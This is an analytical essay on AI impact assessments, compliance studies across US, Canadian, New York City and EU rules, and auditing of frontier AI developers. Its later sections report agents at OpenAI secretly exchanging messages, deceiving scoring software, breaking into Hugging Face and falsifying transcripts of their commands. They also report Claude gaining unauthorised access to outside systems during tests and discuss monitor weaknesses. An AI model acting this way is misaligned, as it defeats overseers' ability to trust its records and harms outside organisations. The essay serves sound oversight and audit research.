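Das and colleagues found that 102 deployed high-impact entries, or 44.9%, left the question about potential impacts blank, 94 of them from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). OMB had given agencies until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the AI. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and reported in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* that the VA had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. These add up to 94, so they are probably the entries the VA had left blank. If so, and if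 nothing else changed, the share with a blank answer fell from 44.9% to about 4%.

Brookings found gaps well beyond the VA. It reported that more than 85% of entries were incomplete, which would be at least 193 of the 227 deployed uses implied by Das and colleagues' percentages. If the two studies counted the same uses, then even if every VA entry was incomplete, about three-quarters of the other agencies' entries must have been too.

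Other agencies responded to the deadline in different ways. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, though its own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. The reclassification may well be correct for a general office assistant. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among those that did not reply and had posted no update.

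These studies rely on what agencies publish, which may make their work look more or less careful than it was. They also provide little evidence about reassessment. Because the rules changed, agencies had to answer the impact assessment question in both years for only 26 of the 1,332 matched uses, far too few to show whether they were keeping their assessments current.

### Canada and New York City

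Canada's record is harder to judge. Kaye counted 22 published assessments by August 2024, but calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many systems the directive covered, and the count doesn't separate new assessments from updates. At least one department has updated an assessment, since the one for the pay-case assistant has an earlier version with a slightly different score. The two assessments of the unemployment benefit model look like an original and an update but were for separate projects. When a department never updates an assessment, the public can't tell whether the system hasn't changed or the department forgot. The Canadian government could settle this by publishing the dates of each system's last and next assessments.

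New York City has been a better test of a fixed annual duty. Since July 2023, employers there may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13.

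The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The duty applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

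*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined the department that enforces New York City's hiring-tool law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The staff also called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, and three-quarters of their test calls never reached the right department.

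Job applicants rarely know that a program rejected them, let alone that its audit is out of date. Regulators will therefore probably receive few complaints, even if many employers break the rules. To find out whether audits happen, a regulator has to investigate, starting with a list of employers that use these tools.

### Assessment as form-filling

Critics often say that assessments become forms that staff fill in because they must, after the real decision has been made. The federal inventories contain plenty of examples they could cite. In many Department of Justice entries, the answer to every question about safeguards was that the person responsible had "relied on DOJ AI governance practices". The Department of Homeland Security was already using a résumé-screening tool when it wrote that the tool's impact assessment would identify the potential impacts. Agencies reported an established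 training programme for the people who act on the AI's output in fewer than one in five high-impact uses.

The EU is making fundamental rights assessments easier to complete. Under its 2026 regulation, the AI Office is to provide a questionnaire template with an automated tool. Deployers may also refer to or reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment, which could save a benefits office from describing the same database twice. These changes could equally lead to assessments that nobody at the office has thought about, especially once staff can have a language model draft the answers.

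But a form can still lead to a decision if someone has to act on a bad answer. The VA and the Department of Labor withdrew some uses when they would otherwise have had to show that those uses met the requirements. Asking everyone the same questions also makes empty answers easy to detect, as the 32 identical sentences show. One defence against such answers would be to require every reassessment to include something a template can't supply, such as the three most serious errors since the last assessment and what the organisation changed after each. An office that has monitored its system can answer this in an hour.

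### Grading one's own work

An organisation that assesses itself judges how serious its own answers are, and under most of these laws it also decides whether the duty applies. The second power may matter more, because an honest assessor can spot a flattering answer in an assessment but has nothing to review if the organisation has decided that it is exempt. FedScoop earlier reported that the share of uses labelled high-impact varied widely between agencies and was very small at the Department of Health and Human Services, despite its work in public health. NASA, which also had a small share, said that most of its AI was still in research.

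Operators should be able to draft their own assessments, because they know their systems best and outside assessors for thousands of systems would be expensive and hard to find, but their classifications still need to be checked. Checking whether a prisoner-scoring tool affects people's rights takes far less time than assessing the tool. OMB's memorandum already lists categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and lets the chief AI officer overrule a colleague who says otherwise. Das and colleagues recommend that agencies also give a reason for every reclassification and keep earlier versions of each entry. At present, a new answer replaces the old one, even if the new one is blank. For example, the VA described the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in 2024 but left the same question blank in 2025.

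The EU's postponed rules have the same weakness, because providers can carry out their own conformity assessments for nearly all the uses in Annex III. Biometric systems are the main exception.

### The cost to small firms

Much of the work in an assessment is the same for small and large companies. If it takes 100 hours a year, that is about 1.25% of the working time of a five-person firm and about 0.00125% for a firm with 5,000 staff. A small developer with several products and frequent updates could spend a noticeable part of the year on reassessment.

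Legislators have mostly responded with exemptions and lighter paperwork. The state laws on frontier AI exempt companies below the revenue threshold. The EU offers simplified documentation to small firms and now to slightly larger ones. More usefully, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the EU's 2026 regulation generally requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. A small firm can then build on the supplier's evidence.

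The number of employees is a poor guide to harm. Five people can sell a hiring tool that screens a million applicants. A more sensible 2025 proposal to amend Colorado's old law would have tied an exemption for some young companies to the number of consequential decisions their systems made. A small firm with few users would have been exempt, but would have lost the exemption as the possible harm grew.

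### Enforcement

New York City's experience suggests that an annual duty achieves little if nobody checks compliance. Colorado may soon have the same problem. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law's disclosure duties and consumer rights, and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week, for all the employers, lenders, landlords and insurers the law covers.

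The AI Office in Brussels will have much stronger powers over the systems it supervises. These are chiefly systems built by the same group of companies as the underlying model and systems in very large online platforms. The office will be able to inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep documents. A company that defies it could face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. How often the office will use these powers is unknown.

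OMB cannot fine agencies, and several departments seem to have missed the federal deadline of April 2026 without any announced penalty. Yet the VA went from 94 blank entries to apparently none within months. A fixed date, a public inventory and questions from a reporter can evidently get agencies to document their assessments, but are less likely to make those assessments good.

### Evidence about harm

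The studies above count documents, answers and classifications. They show that many organisations don't do what the rules require, or don't show that they do, and that deadlines help. There is very little evidence on whether compliance leads to fewer people being wrongly refused a job or misdiagnosed.

The New York audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 32% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that hiring tools are mostly fair, that the audits made employers fix them, or that employers with bad results did not publish them. For example, 20 employers might commission audits, and ten might get a ratio below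 0.8. If those ten decide that the law does not cover their tools and publish nothing, the public will see only the ten good audits. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The closest thing to evidence of reduced harm is that federal agencies withdrew some AI uses, but nobody has reported what those systems would have done if they had stayed in use. Withdrawing a good diagnostic tool because its paperwork was incomplete could also leave patients worse off. Some of the Department of Veterans Affairs' high-impact AI, for example, helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations.

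Researchers could learn more by tracking errors, complaints and overturned decisions in the 44 federal uses that left the high-impact category and the 228 that stayed. This comparison would be imperfect because agencies chose which uses to move and probably moved the less risky ones. A fairer test would introduce a reassessment duty in stages, randomly assigning similar offices to start a year apart. If the early offices then made fewer wrong refusals than the late ones, the duty would be the likely reason. Offices would need to count wrong refusals the same way before and after the duty began, which few have had reason to do.

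## How assessment records support audits

Das and colleagues had to match two years of US federal inventories by hand, partly because agencies rename their AI uses and replace old answers with new ones. Anyone who audits an AI system also needs a record of changes over time, because a single assessment shows only what an organisation believed on one date. A series of assessments can show whether the organisation kept its promises and why it changed its conclusions, but only if it kept the earlier versions and enough evidence to check them.

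### What an auditable record contains

A record has to identify the system assessed by version number and date. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether a test result applies to the system that people were using. The record also has to include the evidence, including samples of raw outputs. A score of 45% on a hacking test might mean that the model failed 55% of the tasks, or that a software fault cut many of its attempts short, and only the transcripts would show which.

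The record should explain how the evidence supports the risk level and when that conclusion would fail. An auditor who has only a score and a rating can't find a weak step in the reasoning between them. The record should also include the decisions, with names, dates and any dissent, and a log of every later change. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, a concern that a record of test scores alone would have omitted.

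The EU Code of Practice requires nearly all of this from developers who sign it. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 cover the model report that goes to the EU's AI Office, and Measure 10.1 covers the documents behind it.

| Measure | What the developer must document |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | The model's design, training, capabilities and uses; the versions available and how their safeguards differ; the principles it should follow and its system prompt |
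| 7.2 | Why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins; when that justification would stop holding; how the developer decided to proceed and whether outsiders had a say |
| 7.3 | Risk estimates; results and methods of all relevant evaluations, with sample outputs; safeguards and their limitations; plans for developing the model over the next six months |
| 7.4 | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification for using no outside evaluator |
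| 7.5 | Developments that could change risks more widely, such as a new training technique or written reasoning that people find harder to follow |
| 10.1 | Detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, kept for at least ten years after it goes on the market; key decisions about risk |

Measure 7.3 is the most useful to an auditor because it requires the developer to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do. The comparison shows how much the developer relies on safeguards to limit the risk. An auditor can later compare the six-month plan with what the developer did.

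The same measure requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Suppose 10% of the outputs have a fault, such as a correct answer that the grading software marked wrong. Five samples would include at least one faulty output only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5), and an auditor would need 29 samples for a 95% chance. An auditor can see what a test looks like from five samples but can't check its results. The AI Office can ask for more, and the developer must also supply any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk.

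When a developer updates the report, it must add a version number and a dated log of the changes. Measure 10.1 is looser because it lets the developer keep its documents in different places and compile them when the AI Office asks. This reduces paperwork, but an explanation compiled two years after a decision may be heavily influenced by hindsight. To show that a document was not written or changed later, the developer could calculate a hash of it on the day it is finished and send the hash to the AI Office. The hash would not reveal the document's contents, but an edited version would no longer match it.

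The public usually gets at most a summary of a model report, but the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026 includes some of what an auditor needs. It has separate sections on changes to the company's thresholds since the last report and on what the company redacts. It also lists four ways its argument about misalignment could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. An auditor who returns a year later can ask what the company has since learned about each one.

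### How an auditor uses a series of records

An auditor might begin with a timeline of the system's versions, incidents, test results and reassessments, and then look for events that should have triggered a reassessment but did not. Some of the dates should come from outside the assessment records, because a supplier's release notes, an invoice for extra computing time or a run of complaints may reveal a change that the organisation never logged.

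Suppose the benefits department's software refuses 1,500 claims a month by itself. Officers review a random 500 of these refusals and overturn the wrong ones. The department has promised to reassess the software if officers overturn more than 4% in any month. An auditor compares two successive annual records.

| | 12 January 2026 | 11 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Trigger for reassessment | More than 4% overturned in a month | More than 4% overturned in a month |
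| Refusals overturned | 2.0% in December | 2.9% over the year |
| Risk level | II | II |

Both figures are below 4%, but the first covers a month and the second covers a year. The change log shows that the department installed version 3.2 on 29 April and version 3.3 on 1 August, so the auditor asks for the monthly counts. Officers overturned ten refusals a month through April, 26 in May, 27 in June, 23 in July and 12 a month after that. May's rate was 5.2%, so the department should have reassessed the software in early June but did not.

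The auditor can also estimate the harm. Officers overturned 5% of the refusals they reviewed in June and July. If the other 2,000 refusals in those months were similar, about 100 were wrong, 60 more than at the old 2% rate. The department could have avoided most of those 60 by going back to version 3.1 in June. It now has to find these claimants, and it can do that only if it recorded which version decided each claim.

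The auditor should repeat the tests that decided the risk level, using the archived version of the system. If the developer recorded 18 passes in 40 attempts and the auditor gets 29 under the same conditions, chance is an unlikely explanation. The developer may have tested the system without one of its tools or stopped attempts too early. Repeating every test would cost too much, so it makes sense to start with results just below a threshold, where a small error could change the risk level.

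To compare promised safeguards with actual ones, auditors need to test the system as well as read about it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for contractors. An auditor who read only the February risk report would have found a description of filters. The auditor could have found the gap by agreeing with Anthropic on a harmless test phrase that the filters should block, then sending it through the contractors' interface.

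A company should also explain any change in its assessment method. Between February and August, Anthropic removed honest mistakes from the harms it counted under misalignment. Such a change can be reasonable, but an auditor should also ask what the new rating would be under the old definition. The auditor can then spend any remaining time on anything that still looks odd, such as a missing month, a sudden improvement, a safeguard with no test results, or a paragraph that staff have copied unchanged for three years.

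### Internal audit and levels of assurance

Large companies often divide this work between three groups. The people who run a system write its assessment, a risk team sets the rules and reviews the result, and internal auditors check both. To be of much use, the auditors should report to the board rather than to the executives whose work they examine. They have permanent access and know where the logs are, so they can readily check every month whether staff acted on the triggers. But the company pays their salaries and usually keeps their findings private, so their work is poor evidence for outsiders.

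Outside auditors need a right of access to the system. The 2021 text of Canada's directive requires departments that license proprietary software to obtain every released version of the components. The government must keep the right to test them for an audit, investigation or court case, and can authorise outsiders to test them too. A department can therefore rerun an old decision on the version that made it. This is much harder when a supplier runs the model on its own computers, because the supplier may have retired that version by the time anyone investigates.

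Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier AI developer can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly describe a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1, which matches the best practice of early 2026, as a baseline for frontier AI, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of the organisation. At Level 4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at Level 3 or 4.

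Stating each audit's level would stop readers from treating all audits as equal. A finding that a filter works might rest on the company's own test results at one level and on the auditor's attempts to bypass the filter at another. The level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so a thorough Level 2 audit could find serious problems that a clean Level 1 audit had missed.

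From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance", according to the law as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Much of the auditor's work will be checking whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer with modest promises could pass easily while one with ambitious promises failed. The audits could still be valuable, because outsiders currently find it hard to tell whether developers follow their frameworks at all.

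### Evaluators inside the company

Some systems are too sensitive to share with an outside auditor by email. Charnock and colleagues recommend embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators usually work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators could inspect the monitoring of internal AI agents, try to get past security controls and talk to the engineers who built them. They could also follow up on surprising answers the same day.

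METR piloted the approach at Anthropic in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That is a good result for so little work, though the test covered only a small part of the company's internal AI use.

Evaluators can visit periodically, after particular events, or unannounced, but Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or material changes. They regard periodic visits with follow-up after events as only a temporary substitute. A permanent team could notice in March that a monitor had stopped working, whereas a team that visited in January and July would have to find this out from logs.

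Under one proposal, evaluators would have access to everything the company's own risk assessors can see, and the company would have to justify refusing any other request. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company would name a senior employee to respond to the findings and publish a plan for acting on them. Evaluators would take serious or unresolved problems to the board or a similar body and, if nothing else worked, to a government agency.

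Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team of six from METR, with company laptops and desks. Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The arrangement is voluntary, so Anthropic could end it.

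### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's reports for a year, with access that varied a great deal.

| Review published | Subject | Non-public material | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on sabotage | Unredacted drafts, written answers and staff interviews | The redactions were justified on balance |
| March 2026 | Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages and answers to over two dozen questions | Some reasoning was weak, and the alignment tests might miss problems |
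| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | Additional documents, some from an earlier review | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | The internal version of the report only | Risk was probably low, but the report could not confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | The private version and extensive other data | Risk was low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

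METR's first review of an Anthropic sabotage report was its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For the second, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete. Anthropic revised its report during the second review, and METR published its opinions of both the February and March versions, with an appendix on the differences. Because METR published both opinions, outsiders can see how much needed correcting and how METR's opinion changed with the revisions.

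METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, shows why an audit should judge the argument separately from the conclusion. Anthropic had rated the risk as very low. METR objected that the report did not adequately support this rating, which is different from finding that the risk was higher. Even when a rating is correct, a poor argument for it is a problem because the developer may reuse that argument for its next model, which could have a different level of risk.

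The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to the review before the October access arrangement, so Anthropic could still have vetoed or redacted it, but it did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and none of the changes altered a conclusion.

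METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. Although a developer can reuse a good monitor with its next model and test it again, it can't count on that model being equally incapable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence for the rating. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and a reviewer would agree with a "low" rating 90% of the time if it were correct and 60% of the time if it were wrong. The reviewer's agreement lowers the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If the reviewer would agree with a wrong rating just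 10% of the time, the estimate would fall below 3%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a reviewer should estimate how often the review would miss a problem.

Examples that Anthropic left out of its public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding such examples may be justified, because a detailed account of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the public version then makes the monitoring look better than it is, and only someone who has seen both versions can correct that impression.

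The same thing happened in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public report had said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

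The public wording removed the uncertainty where it mattered most, though it was not exactly false. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed, so readers needed to know that the company was unsure whether it had.

METR had unusually good access for its broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and it interviewed researchers. It did not request or receive access to the models themselves, although in its earlier pilot with four developers it had been able to use the companies' most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning.

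Most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss. Readers can use the table to see how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the conclusion.

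### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outsiders spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and enough computing access to analyse them quickly. They took no payment and were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

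The transcripts let investigators reconstruct the incident in detail. Agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and worked together to deceive the software that would score them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scoring worked. A log of which computers the agents reached would not be enough to establish this motive, because it appears only in their written reasoning.

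The investigation concentrated on one week. It left out earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes, so the investigators couldn't say whether the fixes would work. Charnock and colleagues also say they could not question the model involved or look directly at data from the relevant computers. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

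Some of the evidence was also false, because the agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found such substitutions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications they saw were small and apparently meant to fool the scoring software, not people. Even so, an auditor can no longer assume that an AI system's log accurately records what it did. The remedy is to have a separate computer record each command in a log that the agent can't change or delete.

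According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants independent investigations to also find out which training led to the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so it would make sense to publish the basic facts first and the causes later.

### Who writes the record and who pays the auditor

The organisation under review writes most of the record and decides what is worth recording. An auditor can partly correct for this by choosing which tests to repeat and which files to open, instead of accepting a prepared selection. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria for the same reason. Under their proposal, the organisation could still correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

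Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident but writes in a personal capacity, argues that companies don't make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that they have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can establish whether a filter was running on 3 March, but it is a matter of judgement whether the risk was "low" on that date, and a second expert's judgement would not verify the first. A developer can help by dividing its conclusion into smaller claims that someone could disprove, such as "our monitor catches at least 80% of planted sabotage attempts".

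Redactions are sometimes necessary, because a full description of a security system would help a thief, but a company can also use them to hide embarrassing findings. Charnock and colleagues would limit the right to redact and leave editorial control with the evaluator, so that an unfavourable finding alone would never justify a redaction. The evaluator would also tell readers whether the missing material affected the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would give the full text to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. If a regulator read it, someone independent of the company would know what the public version left out.

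An auditor who is paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, especially if that company provides a large share of its income. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, using standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want other ways to pay for audits, such as a common fund that every developer pays into and a regulator uses to pay the auditors it chooses. Finally, they propose a body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, similar to the one that supervises auditors of US public companies.

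Declining payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority Anthropic can't take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Rules for accountants would probably exclude some of these METR staff from an audit.

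METR has repeatedly published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which is some evidence against the charge that the two are too close. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because METR depends on an invitation, whereas the law lets a bank examiner stay even if the bank objects. A legal right of access for accredited evaluators would solve this, though a legislature would first have to decide who qualifies.

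Fear of lawsuits can make records less candid. If an engineer writes that a monitor misses half of the dangerous cases, the note warns colleagues but may also give a plaintiff strong evidence against the company. Staff who expect this may discuss the problem in a meeting and write nothing down. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle information that a court demands. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, limited to auditors who follow best practice and written so that it doesn't remove anyone's liability for harm. A fair version might prevent the engineer's warning from being used as an admission, without protecting a company that read the warning and did not fix the monitor.

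### Harms that nobody recorded

An auditor can easily miss a harm that never entered the record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed, and these revealed a fourth incident.

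The fourth incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February risk report. Anthropic therefore assessed the model's risk without knowing that an early version had already broken into a real system during a test. The rating might still have been "very low", since Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but the report's readers should have had the chance to consider the incident. The example also shows that an audit can help before the auditors have read anything, because the people gathering the files may find problems themselves.

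Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test of the search. A search that detected only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that detected 70% would find them about 24% of the time. All four also came from tests built by the same company, so a different kind of incident might be harder to detect.

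An outside team could not repeat this search by reading, because six people each reading one transcript a minute would need more than 700 years of full-time work to get through 481 million. The team also has to search with AI, preferably a model from a different developer, so that Claude is not the only model evaluating Claude's conduct. The team can also plant fake incidents among the transcripts without telling whoever runs the search. If the search finds 45 of 50 planted incidents, its detection rate for incidents of that kind is about 90%.

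For decision systems, the missing records are more often about people. A claimant who gives up after a wrong refusal does not appear in the complaints file, so a department that counts only appeals will conclude that it makes few mistakes. An auditor can phone a random sample of people whose claims the software refused, including those who never appealed, and recheck their cases from the beginning.
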